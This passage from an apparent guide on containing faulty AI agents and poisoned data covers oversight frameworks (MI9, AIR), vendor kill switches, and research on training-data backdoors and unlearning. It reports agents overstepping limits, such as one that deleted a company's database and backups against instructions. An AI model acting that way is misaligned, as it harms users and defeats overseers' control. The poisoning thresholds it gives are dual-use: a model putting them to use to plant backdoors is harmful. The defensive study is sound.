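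The company can act before any incident to reduce how many emails a faulty agent could send. If tokens lasted five minutes instead of an hour, the third option would allow 600 emails rather than 7,200. Limiting the agent to one email every ten seconds would reduce the total to 360, even with the hour-long token. Shorter-lived tokens make the agent depend more on the login service, however, so a brief failure there could interrupt its legitimate work.

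### Graded containment in MI9

Some researchers have tried to build the stopping of agents into the software that supervises them. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe a framework developed at the bank Barclays with four levels of containment:

1. **Monitoring.** The agent continues to work, but the system records more of what it does and a person checks high-risk decisions.
2. **Planning intervention.** The agent can finish its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until somebody has reviewed it.
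3. **Tool restriction.** The agent loses certain tools or gets safer versions, such as read-only access to a database.
4. **Execution isolation.** The agent moves to a controlled environment where its tools return realistic but simulated results, so staff can observe it without any effect on the outside world.

Wang and colleagues would terminate an agent only when these levels fail to control a critical violation. They worry that an abrupt stop could corrupt the agent's state, leave a trade half finished or remove an agent that was supervising others.

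Starting with a mild measure isn't always safe. At the second level, the invoice agent could finish its current batch of payments, which is what the company wants to prevent. A team would have to start at the lowest level that stops the harm, which here is tool restriction. Isolation also doesn't affect programs that the agent left elsewhere.

The framework sorts agents into four tiers and applies stricter containment to those in higher tiers for the same violation. An agent's tier depends on an index of three qualities: autonomy, the ability to adapt, and continuity (how much the agent remembers between sessions). Each quality has four criteria worth up to 3 points each, for a maximum score of 12. The index is the average of the three scores, each divided by 12. If the invoice agent scored 6, 2 and 4, its index would be (0.50 + 0.17 + 0.33) / 3, or about 0.33, which is in the second tier.

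This index doesn't measure an agent's permissions. An agent that plans a canteen's menus could also score 0.33, though it could do far less damage than one with access to the company's bank account. An operator would therefore need to consider permissions as well as the index.

#### Cascading revocation

When an agent starts sub-agents, it may pass on some of its permissions. MI9 records which agent gave which permission to which sub-agent, and gives the permissions an expiry date. If the main agent loses a permission, MI9 can also take it away from every sub-agent that received it. Wang and colleagues call this cascading revocation. If the invoice agent's two sub-agents had each started three more, MI9 would have to cover eight sub-agents, including six that the main agent didn't start itself.

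If a sub-agent breaks a rule, the framework may also more closely monitor the agent that started it. But a cascade follows only recorded permissions. If an agent copied a token into a message, the record might not show it, so the receiving system should still reject that token.

#### What the tests measured

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 invented scenarios. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, produced the logs of the agents' behaviour and judged the results. MI9 detected 99.81% of the violations but blocked only about 58% of the attempts while they were happening. Two comparison systems, built from existing monitoring tools, blocked 12% and 2%.

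The gap between 99.81% and 58% matters most for containment, because a violation the system detects but doesn't block may already have done damage. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the four levels preserved useful work or whether cascading revocation reached every sub-agent. They acknowledge that the framework needs testing on live systems, where behaviour is less predictable, and that it can miss things when an agent's software doesn't expose its internal steps.

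### AIR, an agent that repairs its own incidents

Unlike MI9, which supervises an agent from outside, *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) has the agent check and repair its own work. A developer writes rules in ordinary language, each stating which tool triggers the rule, what counts as an incident, and how to respond. After each step, the agent checks the relevant rules. If it finds an incident, it carries out the repair with its own tools and ends the original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

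In one example, an agent preparing a report on a computer's settings copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. Under the rule, it deletes the copy and checks that no others remain. In another, a simulated household robot pours coffee on a television, so it turns off the television and cleans up the liquid.

Xiao and colleagues gave agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 tasks that were likely to cause harm. They counted an incident only when the agent actually did something unsafe, since it sometimes refused or failed. Added across all categories, their results were:

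| Type of agent | Tasks | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 considered repairable |
| Acts in a simulated household | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) |
| Uses a web browser | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) |

The last column combines containment and recovery, because Xiao and colleagues didn't report them separately. They judged by hand whether each repair had succeeded.

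The perfect score for repairing code incidents excludes most of them. Xiao and colleagues considered incidents in 18 of the 25 categories irreversible, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online, and these made up 445 of the 567 incidents (78%). Some of the labels are debatable because they also cover flawed code that somebody could probably correct before using it, but a repair can't undo the exposure of a file that strangers have already read.

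The 25 incidents that the coding agent missed all involved faults in the code it wrote, such as biased rules or missing instructions for unexpected input, which accounted for 11 of them. Xiao and colleagues say that the agent often didn't produce the intended flaw, so there was nothing to detect. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their decision to count only tasks that caused an incident. In the household tests, the agent noticed every incident but failed to repair nine, including two explosion hazards.

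AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 safe tasks, and a run that fails early may never reach a step that could cause a false alarm. The checks made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

#### Speed, and reliance on the faulty agent

After a harmful step, the coding agent took about 7 seconds to recognise the incident and another 11 to respond. The household agent took 31 seconds in total and the browser agent 38. This is quick enough to remove an exposed file before many people find it, but the check begins only after the harmful step has finished.

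The quality of the rules also matters. When GPT-5 wrote them from a few examples, with no human corrections, detection fell to 85% for code, 96% for the household and 89% for the browser. Some of the rules required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues recommend that people check rules written by a model. They also found that repairs succeeded much less often when the agent had no written steps to follow.

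AIR's main weakness is that the agent that caused the incident also has to recognise and repair it. This can work after an isolated mistake. If an attacker controls the agent, or a fault in its model affects its judgement, nobody should rely on its assessment. Xiao and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, but the agent would still have to recognise its own uncertainty.

AIR also conflicts with the first steps of an outside shutdown, because an agent can't clean up after itself once the team has cut off its model output and removed its tools. A company could let the agent repair small, reversible mistakes and shut it down from outside for anything involving money, private data or deletion.

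### The stop mechanisms announced in autumn 2026

On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced a way to stop agents from the outside. CrowdStrike followed on 3 November and OpenAI on 9 November. The three methods stop different things, so the companies' claims about them are hard to compare.

#### OpenAI's Control Room

Control Room stops model output for jobs such as training experiments and evaluations on OpenAI's research systems. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that no further output is possible within 35 seconds of the order to stop, a figure that comes from OpenAI itself. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent results and no count of how often it has used the system or stopped a job because of a false alarm.

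CIOL also explains that the research process may keep running after it loses access to model output. In the email example, the agent would make no new decisions after 35 seconds, but the script could continue, so the 70-email figure would not apply. OpenAI would need to stop the script separately.

The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. Under a rule introduced in August, OpenAI halts a process if staff can't show within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. A script making two calls a second would make 3,600 calls in that time. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero, as OpenAI hopes to do, would therefore help less than deciding faster. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September, staff had to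 stop one research run by hand about two and a half hours after an alert.

Control Room is fail-closed, so activity stops if the safety mechanism itself breaks. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that this already applied to research on frontier models and would extend to other research within days. An outage could then interrupt a lot of legitimate work. That is acceptable for experiments, which can usually wait, but the same design could ruin the stock in the vaccine warehouse. Control Room doesn't cover the systems that serve OpenAI's customers, but the company says it has other ways to take models down there.

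#### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

CrowdStrike sells security software to companies, and its tool for stopping agents is meant for customers' agents rather than its own. In September, a company representative told SiliconANGLE that CrowdStrike didn't yet have a kill switch for rogue agents. CrowdStrike's November announcement describes a tool that lets an authorised administrator terminate an agent, keep it from restarting on chosen machines, and cut off its access to the company network. The announcement doesn't state how long it takes to stop an agent.

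The available version of CrowdStrike's tool can cut off access to chosen models and AI providers, according to the product page. It does this at a gateway, a central point that a company's AI traffic passes through. Stopping agents by type is still to come, and CrowdStrike says that termination on the agent's own machine will arrive "soon". For now, a company with one faulty agent might have to cut off every healthy agent that uses the same model.

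Cutting off a model also leaves existing scripts and scheduled jobs running. An agent that runs on the same machine as its model may not need the gateway. In a second release, which argues for controls on the machine, CrowdStrike (2026) says that tools that only watch the network can't see such agents. An administrator would still need to revoke the agent's credentials.

In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, said the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". This difficulty applies to all three mechanisms. In a company with 400 agents, an administrator who stops the wrong one interrupts useful work while the faulty one keeps running.

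#### Microsoft's changing permissions

Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions feature gives an agent only the access it needs for an approved task, and that access shrinks or expires as the task changes or ends. Other features continuously assess the agent's behaviour. According to JC's *Microsoft apresenta nova abordagem para proteger organizações contra riscos de agentes* (2026), these features can limit the agent's access, block particular actions, require human approval or stop the agent completely.

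The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* reports Microsoft's claim that a company can contain a risky agent without locking out the employee who uses it. This removes one reason to delay stopping an agent. If an agent shares its user's login, stopping it also keeps the employee from working, and a manager may hesitate to do that over an uncertain alert.

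Microsoft says the response happens at "machine speed", which isn't a measurement. Reducing an agent's permissions also doesn't undo requests that other systems have already accepted, such as the 14 payments in the bank's queue.

Microsoft also offers Execution Containers, which run an agent in an isolated environment and apply the company's rules to its use of files, applications and the network. Microsoft introduced them in June in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), and Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* reports that the company announced their general availability in early October. They are most useful when in place before an incident, because responders have fewer places to search if everything an agent starts has to stay inside its container.

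### When nine seconds is too fast

Stopping an agent from outside helps only if the harm takes longer than the response. The response time is the total time needed to detect the fault, decide what to do, and stop the agent. If a fault does harm at a steady rate, the share of the harm that a team can't prevent is the response time divided by the time the harm would take to finish.

Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, stopping it 35 seconds after the first deletion would have saved about 65% of them, or 31,000 files. If somebody had needed another minute to notice and decide, stopping it would have saved only about 5%, or 2,400.

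Stopping the agent would have saved nothing in the PocketOS case. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, says that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its latest backups in nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing routine work in a test environment. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the most recent backup Crane could recover was three months old. Customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and staff had to reconstruct reservations from payment logs, calendars and emails.

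Nine seconds is much less than Control Room's 35, and half the 18 seconds that AIR's coding agent took to detect and respond to an incident. But even a much faster stop might not have helped. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) reports that the agent deleted everything with a single request to Railway, which hosted the data. Once Railway had accepted the request, stopping the agent would not have cancelled it. By contrast, a team can interrupt an agent partway through deleting 48,000 files one at a time.

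The protections that would have helped needed to be in place before the agent acted. The agent used a token created for managing web domains that also let it delete stored data. The request would have failed if the token had been limited to domains. Railway could have required a person to confirm the deletion, or kept the deleted data for several days in case of a mistake. PocketOS could have kept recent backups with another provider, protected by a credential the agent couldn't read. Crane says he didn't know that Railway stored the backups in the same place as the live data.

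PocketOS had told the agent not to do such things without approval, and Crane says the agent later listed the rules it had broken. A written instruction only affects what a model is likely to do. Protecting the database from an agent that ignored its instructions would have required limits on its access permissions, which determine what other systems will accept.

Temporary permissions might not have helped either, because a token that expired at the end of the task would have been valid for far longer than nine seconds. Giving an agent no more access than its user, as Microsoft and CrowdStrike both propose, would not be enough, because an engineer who manages a database can often delete it. The permissions themselves have to be narrow. Companies can't tell whether they are from a token's name or purpose, so they should take each token that an agent could use and test it on a disposable copy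 of the data, including by trying to delete the copy.

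## Isolating contaminated data, training runs and agent memory

Stopping a faulty agent does not remove the bad data it relies on. If the travel company paused all 40 of its agents on day 12 and restarted them the next morning, they would still have the supplier's wrong cancellation deadlines and would keep misleading customers. Before starting repairs, the company has to isolate the supplier's bad batch in every dataset, model, index and agent memory it has reached.

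### The order of work

The travel company could proceed as follows:

1. Stop new data from entering. Engineers switch off the supplier's feed, or divert it to a holding area that no other system reads, because tomorrow's delivery may contain the same mistake.
2. Pin every program that reads the data to a known good version, here the one saved the day before the batch arrived.
3. Quarantine the batch in storage that only investigators can open, and record its hash so that they can recognise copies.
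4. Pause every job that has already read the batch, such as a training run or a rebuild of the index, and save its state.
5. Find the batch's descendants from the lineage records, including any data that an affected model has generated, and isolate those too.

Engineers pin the data version before quarantining a batch because a program that still expects the batch may crash when it disappears. Pinning also overrides the common default of reading the newest version. But it doesn't help with a job that has already loaded the batch, so engineers have to pause that job separately. If a training job is about to publish a new model, they should pause it before doing anything else.

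The pinned version will also have errors, since some hotels will have changed their deadlines after the company saved it. Until a corrected batch arrives, the agents should tell customers to check deadlines with the hotel.

A quarantined batch can also return if a nightly job copies it from the supplier's server again or an engineer restores a backup that contains it. The company can have its intake software reject any file whose hash is on a quarantine list. An altered copy will have a different hash, so the software should also check the batch number.

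These five steps isolate the damage but don't repair it, and a company with good records could finish most of them in a day. CoSAI puts cleansing data and retraining models in a later phase, eradication and recovery, which may take weeks.

### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting the supplier's file would not undo what other systems have already done with it. What remains depends on where the data went.

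| Where the bad data went | How to stop its use | What remains after deleting the source | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Pause training; withdraw models trained on it | Whatever the models learned | Correct the data and retrain from an earlier checkpoint |
| Retrieval index | Exclude the documents from searches | Copies, summaries and saved answers | Remove every item made from the documents, or rebuild the index |
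| Feedback from live users | Stop training on feedback | Clicks and ratings that the fault influenced | Restore an earlier model and leave out the affected feedback |
| Agent's long-term memory | Block new entries and hide suspect ones | Summaries, rules and messages to other agents | Restore an earlier memory, then add back checked entries |

#### Retrieval indexes

Indexing software usually splits each document into short passages and stores them separately from the file, so deleting the file may leave the passages searchable. Even if the software removes them, an employee may have pasted one into the staff handbook, a model may have summarised several for a list of common questions, and the service may have saved answers based on them.

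If each passage is labeled with its source and arrival date, engineers can exclude the whole batch from search results with one rule. They can then delete saved answers from the affected period and look for summaries. If the passages aren't labeled, it may be easier to rebuild the index from a clean copy of the documents. At 500 passages a second, rebuilding an index of 2 million passages would take about 67 minutes. A rebuild would still bring back the handbook page, because the software would treat it as an ordinary document.

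#### Feedback from live users

Suppose the travel company also has a model that ranks hotels, and retrains it every night on the previous day's bookings. The wrong deadlines in the bad batch make some hotels look unusually flexible, so they get 60 bookings per 1,000 views instead of 40. The ranking model learns to show them higher, where more people see and book them. After the company corrects the deadlines, the model will keep ranking these hotels too high for some time.

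Deleting the batch can't fix this, because the bookings are genuine records in another system. Engineers should stop the nightly training, restore the ranking model from before day 0, and exclude bookings made since then from future training. Excluding only the affected hotels' bookings would not be enough, because those hotels also took customers from their competitors. The company can keep collecting bookings in the meantime, as long as it labels them and doesn't train on them.

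Ratings have the same problem: those that users gave OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would have been a poor guide for training its replacement.

#### Agent memory

An agent's memory is harder to clean than an index because the agent rewrites what it stores. Suppose one travel agent has 300 memory entries and wrote 45 of them after day 0. A search for the affected hotels' names finds 12 of the 45. It misses a thirteenth contaminated entry, "Reassure customers that they can usually cancel late", which the agent inferred from several wrong deadlines.

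Deleting the 12 entries would leave that rule in place. Restoring the memory from day 0 would remove it, but would also erase a customer's request for a wheelchair-accessible room. It is safer to quarantine all 45 entries, run the agent on the other 255, and return each quarantined entry once a person has checked it, starting with those about customers' needs.

Chen and colleagues distinguish between permission to store an item and the item's authority to influence later decisions. A system may keep a document without letting an agent treat it as an instruction. They also point out that a stored item can stop influencing an agent for a while, then start again when the agent retrieves it or loads it into a new system. Quarantining a memory entry therefore requires keeping it out of future searches, transfers and restored sessions as well as the current conversation.

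Proving that the memory is clean takes more evidence than proving that it was contaminated. According to Chen and colleagues, one successful path is enough to prove an attack, but proving a recovery requires checking every relevant place where the influence could become active again. Even if the travel agent gives a correct deadline today, the rule about late cancellation may still affect tomorrow's conversation.

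### Choosing a checkpoint

When bad data has entered a training run, the team can return to a checkpoint from before it arrived and repeat the later steps with clean data. For example, suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and has reached step 50,000. If the bad data entered at step 42,300, the team can return to the checkpoint at step 42,000 and repeat 8,000 steps.

| When the bad data entered | Checkpoint to restore | Steps to repeat | Share of the run so far |
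|---|---|---|---|
| Step 41,300 | 41,000 | 9,000 | 18% |
| Somewhere between 36,500 and 41,300 | 36,000 | 14,000 | 28% |
| Step 3,200 | 3,000 | 47,000 | 94% |

A log of the data used at each training step can save a lot of computing. Without one, the team in the second row has to assume the earliest possible date for the contamination and may repeat 5,000 steps unnecessarily.

The calculation also assumes that the old checkpoints still exist. If the developer keeps only the latest five to save space, the earliest is from step 46,000, and if bad data entered at step 41,300, the developer would have to restart the run from the beginning. If it also kept every tenth checkpoint permanently, it could return to step 40,000 and repeat only 20% of the run.

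A checkpoint needs to include the optimiser state as well as the weights. The optimiser state is a record of recent updates that affects the size and direction of the next ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) resumed the training of Pythia, an open family of language models, from a checkpoint halfway through. They could reproduce the original procedure because Pythia's developers had published the code, intermediate checkpoints and optimiser states. A developer who resumes training from a checkpoint will also need to repeat any fine-tuning done after the main run.

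#### When the data is shuffled

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so a file added before the run started doesn't enter training at a single step. If a file contributes 250 documents spread randomly over 50,000 steps, the first one appears on average at about step 200. The chance that at least one appears in the first 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.98<sup>250</sup>, or about 99.4%, so even the earliest checkpoint is almost certainly affected.

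The team could still return to step 10,000, when the model would have read only about 50 of the 250 documents. This would save 20% of the run, but it only makes sense if the team knows how many documents it takes to cause the fault, which nobody has measured for most faults.

### Why removing most of a bad batch may not be enough

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, studied one simple fault. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a particular phrase. A fault that appears only in response to a trigger is called a backdoor.

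The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

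The percentage of poisoned documents that a team removes from a dataset can therefore be misleading. If a batch contains 5,000 poisoned documents and a filter catches 95% of them, 250 remain, which was enough to create the backdoor in this study. The filter would have to catch 98% to leave only 100. With 50,000 poisoned documents, it would have to catch 99.8%. The tracing method that Shan and colleagues tested on classifiers found 96.8% of poisoned examples, which would leave 1,600 out of 50,000.

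These thresholds apply only to this experiment. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A team therefore can't assume that 100 documents are safe to leave behind.

#### When the share matters more

The share of poisoned examples in a dataset can matter more than their number. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an attack that worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, a 40% share in both cases.

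A commenter on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* suggested a plausible reason. That attack tried to change the model's behaviour broadly, so every clean example counteracted it. But clean data that never contains a backdoor's rare trigger phrase doesn't train the model to stop responding to it. If this is right, adding good data could help with a general fault, such as an unpleasant tone, but not with a backdoor. The travel company's fault may be closer to a backdoor, because a million correct records for other hotels wouldn't correct one wrong deadline.

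#### Retraining on partly cleaned data

Retraining is normally the standard for judging other repairs, but it works only if the team has found all the bad data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison left in the dataset can teach the new model the same backdoor. Di, Douglas and colleagues found in *Hidden Poison* that some examples can hide the effect of others, so removing only part of a bad set can make the problem worse.

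If the travel company can't identify every bad record, it should leave out the whole delivery. It would lose some correct information, such as hotel addresses, but could add this back once the supplier sends a corrected version.

### Repairing a model that has learned from bad data

Retraining a large model can cost so much that developers look for something cheaper. They have four main options:

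| Repair | Effect on the fault | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the bad data | Removes it if the team has found all the bad data | Cost and time |
| Filter what goes into or comes out of the model | Blocks it, but leaves the weights unchanged | Misses cases that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Fine-tune further on clean data | May weaken it | Slow and unpredictable |
| Unlearning | Removes it in some tests | Results vary with the fault, and the model may lose other abilities |

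Unlearning means altering a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use the word too loosely. They want it to apply only when the altered model is close to one trained from scratch without that data. Exact unlearning would produce the same distribution of models as retraining. Approximate unlearning allows a difference up to a stated limit.

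By this standard, teaching a model to refuse questions about an affected hotel contains the fault without removing it, so it is not unlearning. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which supposedly forgotten material came back when someone rephrased a question, fine-tuned the model slightly or compressed it to run on a smaller machine. A company could sensibly use refusals for a few days while it prepares a repair, but should expect them to fail sometimes.

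#### Further training on clean data

Souly and colleagues also tested whether further training on clean data removes a backdoor. They trained a Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the original training data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They tested only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which would produce the longest-lasting backdoor.

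The later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant does not reliably remove poison either. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data, and three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the later training. An attack that disrupted the model's output persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would persist through this stage.

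#### Pawelczyk's tests of unlearning

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether unlearning can repair a poisoned model, in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They poisoned the training data of two small models. One was an image classifier, and the other was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that they fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. They then applied eight unlearning methods and compared the results with retraining.

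The test conditions favoured unlearning. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples, which a real team would rarely have, and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training or fine-tuning.

The researchers used several kinds of poison. Indiscriminate poison makes the model less accurate overall, while targeted poison makes it misclassify particular images. For the film reviews, they used a backdoor, in which a trigger word makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. They also added random noise to some examples, which did little harm but let them measure how much of its influence remained in the model.

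The table gives the image classifier's accuracy after they had poisoned 750 of its 50,000 training images with the indiscriminate kind.

| Treatment | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| None | 81.7% |
| Continue training on the clean images | 87.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a new model to copy the old one except on the poisoned images | 85.5% |
| Continue training only the last layers | 71.2% |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 49.9% |
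| Gradient ascent, which reverses the training on the poisoned images | 10.0% |
| Retrain the whole model without the poisoned images | 89.2% |

Simply continuing to train on clean data recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy. Three of the methods made the model worse, and gradient ascent reduced it to guessing among the ten categories.

Continued clean training usually failed to remove targeted poison or the traces of noise, even though the model's overall accuracy stayed close to that of a retrained model. Gradient ascent reduced targeted poisoning in the image model but not in GPT-2. No method worked on every kind of poison. A team that measured only overall accuracy could therefore restore a model without noticing that it still had a backdoor.

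Researchers often test unlearning by trying to tell whether a particular example was in the training data. Most of the eight methods did well on this test, even though the noise test showed that the poisoned examples still influenced the model.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poison may change a model much more than the same number of ordinary examples would, so a method that uses little computation can't reverse the change. Poison may also change the model in a direction that clean data barely affects, so more training on clean data does little to undo it. They found support for both ideas in simpler models, which are easier to analyze, so neither is certain to explain the failures in full neural networks.

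For the run that had reached step 50,000, the 10% budget is equivalent to 5,000 steps. Returning to step 41,000 would mean repeating 9,000 steps, so unlearning would save little, and its result would be uncertain. Unlearning is more attractive when the bad data entered at step 3,200 and the alternative is to repeat 47,000 steps.

#### Other evidence, before and since

Some earlier results looked better. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reported that its method restored much of an image classifier's accuracy after an attacker had mislabeled up to half of the training images. The method, projected gradient unlearning, is designed to change the model only in ways that don't disturb what it learned from good data.

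*MUBox* (2025) later tested that method and others on a larger image classifier. Projected gradient unlearning could not preserve the model's accuracy when the number of wrongly labelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. How well unlearning worked against wrong labels and backdoors depended heavily on the type of attack and its setting. This agrees with the findings of Pawelczyk and colleagues, although their tests didn't include wrong labels.

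More recent work has had some success with narrower problems. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), researchers trained poisoned language models to state their own triggers, then used those triggers to remove the backdoors. This worked well on five backdoors and did little harm to the models' other abilities. With less accurate descriptions of the triggers, the attacks still succeeded 39% to 100% of the time. A rival method the researchers tested reduced one model's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions on many subjects, from 39.7% to 11.9%.

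A filter based on the triggers the models stated detected poisoned inputs with 89% to 100% accuracy. A company that has an accurate trigger could use such a filter to contain a known backdoor while it repairs the model's weights.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies gradient ascent to models that summarise text. It makes very small changes to the model, checks it on 500 clean examples every ten steps, and returns to the previous checkpoint if the score falls below 95% of the original. Unlearning about 1,000 poisoned examples took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor and hardly affected the quality of ordinary summaries. The checks would have caught the kind of collapse gradient ascent caused in the image classifier. But they only measure damage to good behaviour, so a team would need a separate test of whether the bad behaviour had gone.

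Unlearning may be most useful when the team has identified only some of the bad data, because retraining on the remaining data can then bring the fault back. Schoepf and Foster designed Potion for this situation. Unlearning with Potion reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

A team with a suitable checkpoint and a complete list of the bad data should usually retrain from that checkpoint. If it can't afford to, unlearning is worth trying on a copy of the model while the original stays out of service. The team should then test the copy for both the specific fault and general accuracy. It should also compare the copy with the last checkpoint from before the bad data, which Yoon and colleagues suggest as a substitute when retraining isn't possible.

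### What happens to withdrawn datasets

A developer can quarantine its own copy of a dataset, but once it has published the data, it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded, just as with published model weights. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of photographs or video of people. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, two of the three, had withdrawn them in 2019 after criticism over privacy. Researchers continued to use both, partly because datasets that other people had derived from them were still available.

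A later case involved LAION-5B, a public list of nearly 6 billion links to images on the web, with captions. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 links to suspected child sexual abuse images, about 1,000 of which outside experts had confirmed. LAION, the German non-profit that published the list, withdrew it. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child protection organisations.

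Such images are an exception to the usual advice on quarantine. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, so a company that has downloaded them can't simply keep them for study. It needs immediate legal advice on how to report and delete them.

The new LAION-5B list was a better replacement than most withdrawn datasets get, because anyone with the old list could compare the two and remove the same entries. But a company that had already downloaded the images had to find and delete the files itself, and models trained on the images kept whatever they had learned. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, was trained on part of LAION-5B. Runway removed its copy of the model from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users kept copies available there.

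## Keeping a fault from spreading between connected systems

People spread a faulty dataset or model by copying it, but connected systems can also pass on a fault while they work. Suppose one of the travel company's agents has wrongly concluded that customers can usually cancel late. It tells a second agent, then saves the rule in notes that all 40 agents read. If the company shuts down only the first agent, the other 39 will still find the rule in the notes. Responders therefore have to stop the systems they know are faulty and also cut the links between systems.

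### Where to cut each link

| Route | Where to cut it | Useful work that stops |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | The server or queue that delivers them | Handovers and joint tasks; each agent can still work alone |
| Shared memory or files | The shared store: block new entries and hide recent ones | Sharing progress; anything that depends on recent notes |
| Shared credentials | The system that accepts the credential | Every program that uses it, including healthy ones |
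| Common software packages | The point where the company's machines download packages | Updates, including security fixes |
| Training on another model's output | Between the generated data and the training job | New training on that data; existing models keep running |

Agents pass faults to each other most easily when any of them can post to a shared channel and nothing checks who sent a message. Dehghantanha lists these as the typical conditions for an attack that cascades through a group. Engineers should block messages in the system that delivers them, because an agent told to ignore other agents may not do so.

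Engineers don't always have to block all communication between connected systems. A booking agent could still send a payment agent a reservation number and an amount in fixed fields that don't allow free text. Engineers can also let agents read messages but not save them. Chen and colleagues point out that the same content can be harmless as temporary context, unsafe as a lasting memory, and critical once an agent turns it into a rule for its work.

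When programs share a credential, isolating one disrupts the others. If 12 programs log in to a database with one password, the team can't shut out the faulty program without stopping the other 11. Giving each program its own credential takes some administrative work but lets the team cut off only the faulty one.

A software package is ready-made code that developers include in their own programs. One bad package can affect thousands of otherwise unconnected companies, and tools that monitor agents may not detect it. For example, Wang and colleagues exclude compromised outside software from the scope of MI9, their framework for supervising agents.

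### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. For connected systems, R is the average number of further systems each affected system affects:

R = contacts per hour × chance that a contact passes on the fault × hours before isolation

Suppose an affected agent contacts six others an hour, each contact has a 10% chance of passing on the fault, and the team isolates each agent five hours after it becomes affected. Each affected agent then passes the fault to 6 × 0.1 × 5 = 3 others on average, so R is 3. The first agent affects three others, those three affect nine, and those nine affect 27, which brings the total to 40 after three generations.

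If the team isolates each agent within one hour, R falls to 0.6. Each generation is then smaller than the one before, and the expected total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

| Hours before isolation | R | Expected total affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 40 after three generations, and still growing |

The spread eventually dies out if R is below 1, which here means isolating each agent within an hour and 40 minutes. Isolating agents well before that limit is worthwhile because taking 1.5 hours instead of 1 quadruples the expected total number of affected agents. The time is measured from when an agent becomes affected, so a team that responds ten minutes after an alert is still too late if the alert took two hours to arrive.

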